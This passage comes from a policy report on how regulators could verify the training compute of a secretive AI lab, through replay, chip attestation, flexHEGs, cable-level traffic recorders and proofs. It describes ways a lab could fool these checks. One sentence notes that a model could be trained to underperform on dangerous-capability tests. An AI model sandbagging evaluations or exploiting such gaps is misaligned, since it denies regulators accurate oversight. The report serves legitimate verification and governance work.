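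A lab could also cheat through the training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a program that appears to train a model but overwrites its weights with values hidden in the data. Replaying this program would reproduce the lab's checkpoints exactly, so the verifier also has to check that the code does ordinary training. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which checks would be enough.

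Reinforcement learning is harder to check this way because the model produces its own practice attempts during training, so the lab can't fix the data and their order beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the lab didn't generate the data in a way that would help a forger. Until someone shows how to do this reliably, transcripts of reinforcement learning will be easier to forge than transcripts of pre-training.

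### Why honest runs differ

Even an honest replay may not match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, which creates tiny differences that grow over many training steps.

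A verifier can allow for this with a tolerance. Su and colleagues set their tolerances from honest replays on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. When they reused tolerances in new settings, the check wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average, and 1.1% in the worst case. An audit with 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 15% of the time at the average rate, and 96% at the worst-case rate. A single mismatch should therefore lead to a closer look, not a fine. A wider tolerance would reduce false alarms but leave more room for cheating.

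The alternative is to make the arithmetic repeatable. Most machine-learning software has a setting that gives identical results each time on the same machine, which may be enough if the verifier has identical equipment. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip by calculating in higher precision and recording how the original machine rounded.

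In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with software that adds numbers in the same order on every machine, which makes training somewhat slower. An auditor can repeat any step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same answer down to the last bit. The order of the data doesn't depend on how many chips took part, so one machine can repeat a step that a whole cluster performed. Because the results must match exactly, a lab can't hide a change within a margin of error, but it has to use the special software from the start.

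### Storage and the cost of checking

Consider a model with a trillion parameters, trained for 90 days on 40,000 H100s. At 12 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser's averages, each checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes. The spacing of the checkpoints then determines the cost of both storage and replay:

| | Every hour | Every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 2,160 | 12,960 |
| Storage | 26 petabytes | 156 petabytes |
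| Storage cost at $20 per terabyte per month | $0.5 million a month | $3.1 million a month |
| Chip-hours to replay 300 segments | 12 million | 2 million |
| Replay cost at $2 per chip-hour | $24 million | $4 million |

Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes cuts the cost of replay by $20 million but adds about $2.6 million a month in storage, so it is cheaper only if the lab can delete the checkpoints within about seven months. The $4 million for replay is about 2% of the run's $173 million cost, but the replay would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for 83 days.

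The lab can also delete most checkpoints as it goes. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, it commits to the checkpoints from each pass through the data, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the checkpoints for the others. This cut storage by a factor of five to 17. But the lab mustn't be able to work out when the verifier has used up its checks, because it could then cheat for the rest of the run.

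Su and colleagues instead kept one checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which reduced storage almost 2,000-fold compared with saving every step. Each replay is then much longer, and the tolerance may have to be looser, but none of the attacks they tried succeeded at this spacing. The whole scheme added 14.3% to the computation.

### Who runs the trusted machine?

To replay a segment, the verifier needs the lab's data, code and weights. The lab can limit how much data it reveals. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a tree of hashes that lets a verifier check a few batches without seeing the rest. In the ten-minute example, 300 segments contain 2.3% of the data. But replaying even a few segments can expose the weights, because a single checkpoint late in the run is almost the finished model.

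Shavit proposes a trusted cluster with no outside connection. The lab brings its records there, the machines check them against the hashes and replay the segments, and the verifier learns only whether the records passed. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and operate the chips while the lab controls everything that leaves the building. The verifier can then trust the result, and the lab can make sure that nobody steals its model.

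Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted facilities "a tall order", but they are thinking of rival states. A government and a company under its laws should find it easier to agree on such a facility, although the company would still worry about leaks.

A conflicted cloud provider shouldn't operate the trusted cluster, because it could simply report that every segment had passed. This is a problem for any training that SSI did on Google's TPUs, because the natural machine for replaying it is another TPU, and those are mostly in Google's data centres. A verifier could rent some and mix in altered segments to see whether the machines report a mismatch, but the lab's secrets would still be in a competitor's building. The verifier could use other chips with software like Donaghy and colleagues', but only if SSI had used that software for the original training.

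### What researchers have demonstrated

By late 2026, researchers had made replay work on real language models, though not on frontier ones.

| Work | Model and training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, from scratch | Replay exposed secretly added data |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2, 117 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned | Exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip |
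| Su and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Caught every attack they tried, using a tolerance |
| Donaghy and colleagues, 2026 | Open-1B, 1.6 billion parameters, from scratch | Any step repeatable exactly on different hardware |
| Xia and colleagues, 2026 | Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 2,100 steps repeated exactly |

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) also reports tests on training runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replay, and say this adds little work for the trainer.

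The method is further from frontier use than the larger models in the table suggest. Xia and colleagues froze the original models and trained only a small set of added weights, so their checkpoints were far smaller than those of a full training run. Open-1B is a better comparison because its developers trained the whole model, but the trillion-parameter model in the example is about 600 times as large. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a survey from April 2026, calls checking repeated runs within a tolerance promising but says it doesn't yet exist at frontier scale.

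In principle, replay can be used on models of any size, and Choi and colleagues found that their memory test worked better on larger ones. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. A lab would have to keep exact records across tens of thousands of chips, through daily hardware failures, without slowing training much. A regulator could start with pre-training, where the methods are most mature, and ask a lab to demonstrate replay on a smaller run first.

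### Replay at a lab that releases nothing

SSI could take part in all of this without releasing a model, because a verifier works from the lab's checkpoints, code and data. The verifier would learn far more from these than from questioning a finished model through a public website. It can also confirm the size of a run without publishing anything about the method, which is one way replay suits a secretive lab.

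But a lab with no public model can easily mislead the verifier. Suppose SSI submitted perfect records of a modest training run while secretly training a much larger model. Every replay of the modest run would pass. If a company sells access to a model, a verifier can at least check whether the submitted checkpoints match the model that customers use. For SSI, the verifier needs some other way to link the records to the machines. Shavit's fingerprints, which the chips themselves might sign, are meant to provide that link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a data centre's network traffic instead.

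Replay is more useful when inspectors know how many chips a building contains. In the earlier example of 80,000 H100s, the owner labelled 70 million chip-hours as inference and small experiments. Inspectors could choose some of those jobs at random, weighted by their chip-hours, and ask the lab to reproduce the outputs. If the lab had really used most of that time for a secret training run, a handful of checks would probably expose it. Baker and colleagues warn that a lab might pad its accounts with duplicate jobs or useless calculations, so inspectors would also have to check that the jobs needed as much computing as the lab claimed. These checks would not reveal chips in buildings the inspectors didn't know about.

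Someone must also have the power to demand the records. Refusing the checks is weak evidence of guilt unless the lab had a duty to cooperate, though Shavit says refusal would be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. At present SSI could refuse and reasonably say it was protecting its research. The president could use Section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require SSI to keep records. He would have to do so before the run began, because a lab that has thrown away its checkpoints can't recover them without repeating the whole run.

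## Attestation signed by the chips

A lab could pass every replay check by handing over perfect records of one run while its machines carried out another. The chips could link the records to the machines through attestation, which means signing statements about the software they run. Cloud customers already use attestation to check that nobody has tampered with a machine they rent.

### How a chip signs for its own software

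*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key at the factory and issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the secret key. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the secret key is part of the silicon and no software can read it, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

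When the machine starts, each piece of software takes a hash of the next piece before handing over control. A protected register combines the hashes one at a time:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of software)

With this process, called measured boot, changing one line of the operating system changes the final value. A related feature, secure boot, prevents the chip from running any system software that lacks an approved signature, usually the chip maker's.

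The customer's program then runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the chip encrypts. The host's administrators control the rest of the machine, but they shouldn't be able to read or alter what is inside the TEE.

To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the register's value and the versions of its firmware (its built-in software). The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, which is the root of trust, and compares the register's value with the value the approved software should produce.

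The approved software could be a training program that counts its own operations and signs the total with a key that exists only inside the TEE. If the report matches, the verifier can accept the total without seeing the data or the weights. But the hashes have to cover everything that affects the count. If a settings file outside them can switch the counter off, the report will still match but the total will be wrong. Gloria Z notes that such gaps were a major theme when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service.

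### What Nvidia and Google offer

Nvidia sells these features for its AI chips (GPUs) as Confidential Computing. On the H100 and H200, it can protect eight GPUs and four switches together, but Nvidia dropped encryption of the fast links between the GPUs in this mode to improve performance. Blackwell servers protect up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links. The new Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to Nvidia.

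A run on 40,000 GPUs would therefore need about 5,000 eight-GPU servers or 556 racks. The verifier has to know that all of them belong to the same cluster and that none is a stand-in. In a relay attack, for example, a tampered machine forwards the verifier's request to an unmodified machine elsewhere and returns that machine's response. At a conference in June, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's method for attesting several machines together and listed relay and substitution attacks among the problems they had encountered.

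Nvidia's attestation is also typically a one-off check at start-up. It can confirm which software the machine launched on the first day of a run, but it doesn't count the operations over the next 90 days. The lab or the verifier would have to supply a program to count them.

The performance loss looks modest. In NVIDIA's tests on a large language model, Confidential Computing reduced each GPU's output by 1% to 7.5%. Those tests measured inference, and the loss could be larger in training, which involves much more traffic between machines. A 5% loss would add about $9 million to the cost of the $173 million run in the earlier example.

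The evidence on Google's TPUs is less clear. Baker and colleagues list Google among the chip designers that have built or announced some form of confidential computing, and Gloria Z notes that Google mentions protected TPUs in the design of its private AI service. That service runs trained models for users, which is a much smaller job than training a model across tens of thousands of chips. SSI may have been unable to get attestations for the research it did on TPUs in 2025.

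### Adding up the work of many chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using signed receipts to total the computation done across many chips. The security hardware beside each chip would attach a receipt to every result the chip passes on, recording how many operations went into that result. The receipts would stay with the results through to the finished weights. The lab could then show the verifier a single statement, such as "this model took fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations", without revealing the details.

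Adding the receipts together would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip keeps only a running total, B reports 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes keeping a separate figure for every chip that has contributed. When new data arrives, the receiving chip updates each contributor's figure only if the new one is higher. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. For 40,000 chips, the list would take up little more than a megabyte.

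A lab could try to cheat by disguising a half-trained model as training data, which would restart the count of operations from zero. Limiting the amount of incoming data wouldn't prevent this, because the weights are small compared with the data. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while 17 trillion tokens of text take up about 68 terabytes at four bytes per token, so the weights would add only 3%. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor inspect samples of the data and approve its hash, or accepting only data whose hash is at least three months old. They estimate that, with a limit of 10^26 operations per run, the three-month delay would make a disguised run of 10^27 operations take at least 30 months.

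Receipts would suit reinforcement learning better than replay does, because the hardware can track practice data as the model produces it. But they might miss the computing spent on failed attempts if the chips never pass those on. Receipts would also avoid the need to decide when training has finished. If SSI's models do keep changing their weights while in use, the total attached to the weights would keep rising.

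Simpler systems can already use existing chips. In April 2025, two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY's design, the processors sign a record of the software they start with, and a temporary key signs the code and data they load later. An auditor still needs the lab's detailed logs to check the training.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

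The receipts are part of a larger proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a much simpler "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would keep the records, check them and sign the result. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would show the damage or erase its secret keys.

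| | Confidential computing on sale | Proposed flexHEGs |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Protect a customer's model and data from the host | Prove to outsiders how the chips were used |
| What the hardware signs | Usually its state at start-up | Records of the work throughout a run |
| Design | Mostly secret | Open to inspection |
| Who approves new firmware | The manufacturer | Several parties, if the owner or a treaty requires it |
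| Physical protection | Limited | A sealed enclosure around the chips |

FlexHEGs could also block a run that broke a rule, though Petrie and colleagues treat blocking as optional. Blocking would give whoever controls the rules the power to stop a company's machines, and a government that only wants to check SSI's declarations doesn't need that power.

The proposal's main drawback is timing. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large data centres by 2027. But they estimated that a manufacturer building them into its chips would need one to four years to change the designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier training. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the transition would end between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Adding the hardware to existing machines would be faster. Nvidia already lists the Vera Rubin NVL72 as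 available, so SSI's new systems will probably have only the features Nvidia built in.

### The chip maker becomes the witness

With attestation, a verifier doesn't have to take the cloud provider's word for which software ran. Nvidia advertised this on 21 October 2026, when it launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service for frontier developers that rent dedicated servers, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The lab operates and checks the machines itself and doesn't have to trust the company that owns them.

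But the verifier now has to trust the chip maker. Anyone who has a copy of a chip's secret key, or who can certify new keys, can sign a valid report about software that never ran, even without the chip. Nvidia installs the keys and supplies the certificates. It also publishes the reference values for genuine firmware and runs the services that compare reports with those values and confirm that certificates are still valid. A verifier can do the comparison on its own computers, but it still needs Nvidia's keys and reference values.

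If SSI rents Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from a cloud company that depends on SSI as a customer, attestation shifts trust from that company to Nvidia, which also has a conflict of interest because it invests in SSI. Attestation changes very little on TPUs, because Google designs the chips, runs the cloud, reportedly owns part of SSI and builds rival models.

Still, a chip maker has less room to misreport a run than a cloud provider does. The provider's figure depends on the utilisation it assumes, whereas a signed count leaves little to judgement. To hide a run for SSI, Nvidia would probably have to forge reports or weaken its own firmware. One leaked forgery would damage a product that it also supplies to customers such as Apple, and a minority stake in one lab seems far too little to justify that risk.

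Quieter failures that don't require anyone to lie are more plausible. Nvidia could be slow to cancel certificates after someone finds a flaw in its chips, or it could decline to build the counting feature that a regulator asks for.

### Ways to rely less on the chip maker

Several parties could share control of the firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor accept an update only if k out of n named parties sign it. If Nvidia, SSI, a regulator, an auditor and a university could each sign, and the processor required three signatures, Nvidia and SSI could not install dishonest firmware by themselves. But Nvidia might still have a copy of the chip's own signing key.

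A chip can avoid this by generating its key from tiny random differences in its own circuits. The factory then never needs a copy, but someone still has to record which public keys belong to real chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party overseeing production publish its own list. If Nvidia later invented a key for a chip that didn't exist, the key would be missing from the other parties' lists. This is a good solution for future chips, but observers can't watch the production of chips SSI already has.

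Some current servers have Nvidia GPUs but main processors from Intel or AMD, which use their own keys, so a complete forgery would need help from two companies. Intel offers a service that checks both sets of evidence together (Intel, 2026). Its independence is limited, since the GPU evidence still depends on Nvidia's keys and Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel. In Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia makes the main processors too.

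Chip makers could also publish the designs of their security hardware, so that outsiders could look for back doors. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already exist, and Nvidia would need to publish only the part of the GPU that holds the keys and signs the reports. Baker and colleagues warn that the published part might be a decoy, so someone would have to check that it controls what it is supposed to control.

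An independent laboratory could compare the finished chips with the published design by stripping them layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. This destroys the chips, but the sample can be small. If half the chips in a cluster had altered circuits, ten chips picked at random would include at least one altered chip 99.9% of the time. Ten H100s would cost about $300,000 at $30,000 each, and the laboratory's work would cost extra. The laboratory can't detect copied keys, so every chip would pass even if Nvidia had kept copies of all the keys. Laboratory checks are therefore much more useful for chips that generate their own keys.

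Separate monitoring hardware would reduce the reliance on Nvidia the most. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Another company could make the card, or several companies could make processors that check each other's results. The card could monitor traffic between racks but not within one, which is enough to detect a frontier run. Even if a Rubin GPU were fifty times as fast as an H100, one rack at 34% utilisation would perform fewer than 10^25 operations in 90 days, so a run above 10^26 operations in that time would have to send traffic between racks.

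Nvidia also makes the network cards in its Vera Rubin racks, but cloud companies can substitute others. Amazon used its own cards in an earlier generation of Nvidia racks. A verifier would want a card maker with no stake in SSI or its rivals, which rules out Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The verifier would also need the host's cooperation, and probably Nvidia's.

### Doubts about physical security

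Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly to protect an honest customer from a dishonest host or from other software on the same machine. In verification, the customer is the party that might cheat, and it might have the machines in its own building for years. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its version of confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, according to Petrie and Aarne.

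Similar products have a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues found several cases in which researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but a flaw in the circuits may require replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

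The small devices that protect banks' cryptographic keys have stronger enclosures. AI chips give off far more heat and need regular repairs, so engineers would have to adapt the enclosures considerably. In the meantime, seals, cameras and surprise inspections could make tampering riskier.

These doubts are most serious for a treaty between rival states. To cheat, a company under domestic law would have to tamper with tens of thousands of chips without any technician reporting it, unless it found a software flaw that worked on all of them at once. Petrie and Aarne think even the limited security of existing chips may be enough for domestic regulation.

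### Attestation at a lab that releases nothing

The chips can sign the same reports whether SSI sells its model or only uses it internally. SSI also has its own reason to use the feature, since it would help prevent Google or another host from accessing its weights.

However, the feature is optional, and the customer normally uses the reports to decide whether to trust a machine with its secrets. SSI could check reports every day without a regulator seeing any of them. A law would have to require the lab to switch the feature on and specify how to count operations and who receives the reports. It would also have to deal with missing reports. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip store a count of the certificates it has signed, so that a lab couldn't delete one unnoticed. These measures would still miss chips that lack the feature or that the regulator doesn't know about.

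Someone also has to read the code, because a hash identifies a program exactly but doesn't show the verifier what it does. SSI would have to show an auditor at least the counting software and enough of the rest to prove that the training code can't bypass that software. This may be the hardest condition to accept for a lab whose methods are its main asset.

Even with a perfect record of the code, the verifier couldn't be sure the project was safe. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for weaknesses in software. The chips can't detect whether its user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

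A TEE could run a regulator's safety tests on an unreleased model while hiding the weights from the regulator and the questions from the lab. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Such testing would let officials examine an SSI model that they could not otherwise reach. But a lab might train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

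## Attestation without a trusted chip maker: network recorders and zero-knowledge proofs

When chips sign their own records, officials have to trust the chip maker, which for SSI means Nvidia or Google. In several designs from 2026, a verifier instead records the traffic in a cluster's cables, or the lab proves mathematically that it did the training it declared. The researchers mostly had agreements between states in mind, so how their designs would work for SSI has to be inferred from their assumptions.

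### Making the accounts balance

Most of these designs provide data for compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the compute used by the declared jobs and compares the total with the cluster's capacity. If the jobs used nearly all of it, too little remains for a hidden run.

A lab with 1,000 H100s has 24,000 chip-hours available each day. If it declares 15,000 for training, 6,000 for inference and 2,000 for experiments, and logs another 760 as lost to repairs, that leaves 240 chip-hours, or 1%, for anything else.

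The books don't have to balance this well. A hidden run would need at least this share of the cluster:

share = threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds)

On 80,000 H100s over 90 days, a hidden training run of 10^26 operations would need 10^26 ÷ (6.15 × 10^26), or about 16%, of the chip time at the chips' full 16-bit speed. At a more realistic 34% utilisation, it would need 48%. A verifier who can account for 85% of the chip time can therefore rule out a second 16-bit run above the threshold. Training in an 8-bit format needs about half as much time, so a careful verifier would aim to account for 92%.

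Replaying a sample of the declared jobs would test whether they were real. Chip-hours are a harder problem, because they measure computing imperfectly. At 34% utilisation, a chip's arithmetic units are idle for about two-thirds of the time it spends on a declared job, and the accounts can't show whether the lab used that spare capacity.

Power readings may help, because extra arithmetic uses extra electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computing an operator who is trying to hide it could do under a given power record. It also considers how much more a verifier can conclude with additional information.

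*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals are too coarse, because an official who knew only how many operations went into a model, or how a cluster divided its time between training and inference, would learn little about what the lab was developing. This is a strong objection if the aim is to restrict particular kinds of AI research. It matters less for a reporting law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because the total determines whether the law applies.

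### A recorder on every cable

The accounts need records that the lab can't rewrite later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Naci Cankaya and four colleagues first released in April 2026, proposes collecting these records from the cables. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this paper and five others for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). MIRI is a non-profit that favours an international agreement to restrict AI development.

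The recorder works in four steps:

1. The verifier and the lab place a device on every link between the cluster and the outside world, so that all traffic in either direction passes through it.
2. The device cleans the traffic. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
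3. It takes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The lab keeps the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The lab must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the recorded output.

With 3,200 such challenges, the verifier would have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of the records were false.

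The verifier worries that the lab might tamper with the device, and the lab worries that the verifier might use it to steal secrets. Cankaya and colleagues address both concerns with optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre between two outputs. A splitter on the line to the verifier gives the lab a copy of everything sent, so the lab can confirm that only hashes leave. The lab also controls when the hashes are sent, so that the device can't use their timing to signal to the verifier. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the lab hasn't altered the hashes.

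The cleaning step needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The device then compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, if the lab's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1010, the result is 1100. If either side chose its digits at random, the result is random too.

This arrangement does not require a processor that both sides trust. A regulator could buy the parts from a company with no stake in SSI, and would not need Nvidia's signing keys or Google's account of what crossed the boundary.

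### What the recorder assumes

The design depends on the tapped cables being the only way for data to get in or out. Somebody has to watch the building for radio transmitters, extra fibres and other links, a task Cankaya and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The recorder also doesn't reveal whether the lab has chips elsewhere.

They also assume that most of the traffic comes from a company answering outside customers' requests to a language model. Replaying the answers doesn't always reproduce them exactly, because of the rounding differences that also affect replayed training. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences leave about 0.1 bits of information per token unexplained. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

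200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a terabyte of undeclared data could leave in less than three days. This worst-case rate assumes that every chip is serving customers at full speed, and exact replay would reduce it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that two widely used inference programs give repeatable outputs without slower settings, provided the lab records the right details of its set-up. According to MIRI, the auditor doesn't need identical hardware.

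The recorder still needs testing. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that a recorder could reach that speed because engineers have already built similar traffic-cleaning equipment for 100-gigabit links. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. This seems cheap enough that a government interested in verification should pay for one and have security specialists try to break it.

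### Recording a cluster with no customers

The recorder's job would be easier at SSI because it has no customers. If SSI's staff received 100,000 tokens a second from the cluster, and 0.1 bits of each token were unexplained, the unexplained data would total 10,000 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 25 years to leave the cluster.

Incoming traffic would probably be modest too. The 17 trillion tokens of text in the earlier example take up about 68 terabytes, which one 100-gigabit link could deliver in an hour and a half. If the same link ran at full speed for 90 days, it would carry 97 petabytes, and the lab would have to keep all of it for possible challenges. Training on video would need far more storage, but a lab keeps its training data anyway.

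SSI also has its own reason to cap outgoing traffic. A frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a cap makes them slow to steal. Anthropic already uses such limits to protect its weights, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

A network recorder reveals less about a model that is used only inside the cluster where it was trained. A company that sells access to a secret model has to send its outputs to customers, and the recorder can capture them. SSI could instead train a model, use it in the same cluster to run experiments or improve its successor, and send out only short summaries for its researchers. Cankaya and colleagues say that their recorder makes it hard to extract the results of undeclared work but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. At SSI, the recorder would therefore miss much of what a regulator would want to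 know.

They are therefore also working on taps for the network inside a data centre, which would capture some of the numbers that machines exchange during training. These would suit SSI much better, because a frontier training run on today's systems has to send data between racks even if nothing leaves the building. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so a million training steps would produce 2 exabytes. Storing that much data at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $40 million a month. The lab would have to keep the hashes instead and recreate the traffic by replaying selected steps, which works only if the replay is exact.

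The recorder also has to cover the right machines. If SSI rents part of a larger Google data centre, Google would have to separate SSI's network from those of its other tenants and let the verifier install and guard the taps. Google could refuse, and without a law requiring it to cooperate, it probably would if SSI objected. But once the recorder was running, Google would have much less control over the evidence than it has over its own logs.

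### How much of the output can the lab explain?

Two other ICML papers propose different ways to judge what a cluster was doing. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* routes all traffic through a verifier-owned device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the lab must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The aim is to limit how much information could have come from undeclared work, even if a replay never matches perfectly.

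Information theory gives the standard way to measure this:

unexplained bits = −log2(probability that the permitted computation gave to the actual output)

If the permitted model gave the recorded token a probability of 50%, one bit is unexplained. At 99%, about 0.0145 bits are unexplained. If a cluster produces a billion tokens a day, each with a probability of 99%, about 14.5 million bits, or 1.8 megabytes, would be unexplained each day. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, so sending them out through the unexplained bits would take roughly 3,000 years.

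The proposal describes three ways to redo the computation without exposing the lab's secrets. The lab can do it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside one the lab controls, or the lab can provide a zero-knowledge proof. The first two would need less computing than the proof, but somebody has to build and guard the enclosure. The proposal includes only a plan for a prototype, so its value for a real data centre remains uncertain.

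For SSI, it has the same strength and weakness as the recorder. A small amount of outgoing text is easy to explain, but explaining it doesn't account for everything that happened inside. The lab would also have to say which computation produced each output, which is simple for a chatbot's answer but much harder for a researcher's notes on an experiment, since a person wrote them.

### Proving that a data centre could not have trained a frontier model

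The other proposal requires less information about each job. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a property, compartmentalization, that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A workload is compartmentalized, roughly, if it consists of small separate jobs that don't need to share much information.

If a trillion-parameter model reads a very long prompt of a million tokens, the prompt takes up about 4 megabytes, at four bytes per token. Anyone with the fixed model and the prompt can repeat the job, whatever the rest of the data centre was doing. Processing the prompt takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^18 in total.

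A training step depends on all the steps before it. To repeat one from the middle of the run, you need the weights and the optimiser's averages from that point, which take up about 12 terabytes for this model, or three million times as much data as the prompt. You could instead start from the beginning, but then you need all the training data and up to 10^26 operations, 50 million times as many as for the prompt. A verifier can therefore set limits on data and computing that are ample for the prompt but far too low to repeat a training step either way.

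The paper introduces protocols for checking that a data centre stays within such limits, and argues that no data centre could pass these checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to fit the limits. The lab wouldn't have to reveal confidential information. If the argument holds, the protocols would be attractive to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that wants to show that it uses a data centre only to serve customers.

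SSI's machines probably spend most of their time on training and experiments, so the main cluster would fail the test for legitimate reasons. A failed test would show that some training had taken place, which SSI is unlikely to deny, but not whether it exceeded 10^26 operations. The test would be more useful for a separate cluster that SSI declared as inference only. If that cluster accounted for 50 million of the 70 million chip-hours labelled as inference and experiments in the earlier example, inspectors would have only 20 million left to check by other means.

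Even that might not work if SSI's models adjust their weights while in use, as some people speculate. Inference is easy to split into independent jobs because the model stays the same between them. If each answer changes the model slightly, a verifier needs the earlier changes to reproduce the next answer, and inference becomes more like training.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes enforcing a similar separation physically, by dividing a data centre into pods, each just large enough to run a finished model, and limiting the traffic into and out of each pod. In its example, a pod is one rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs with a limit of 1 gigabit per second in each direction. At that speed, one set of updates for a trillion-parameter model would take more than four hours to leave a pod, while an ordinary training step takes seconds.

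Lucid estimates that a lab trying to train a model with 60 trillion parameters under these limits would need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. A limit ten times higher would reduce that to 35 times. An AI research tool produced this analysis, and Lucid has not yet built the system or tested it against attacks, so the figures need checking. The design also gives weaker assurance about models smaller than current frontier models. SSI couldn't accept it for its main cluster without giving up the work that investors paid $7 billion for.

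### Zero-knowledge proofs, and why they looked impractical

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In principle, SSI could prove that it had trained a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, on data it had committed to beforehand, without revealing the data, the weights or the model's design. The verifier would rely on the mathematics of the proof instead of trusting the chip maker.

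These proofs are usually quick to check but very expensive to produce. In 2023 Shavit judged that they could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. Baker and colleagues later estimated that a proof would cost around 500,000 times as much as the training, and warned that it would expose the model's architecture. At that rate, proving the whole $173 million run would cost about $87 trillion.

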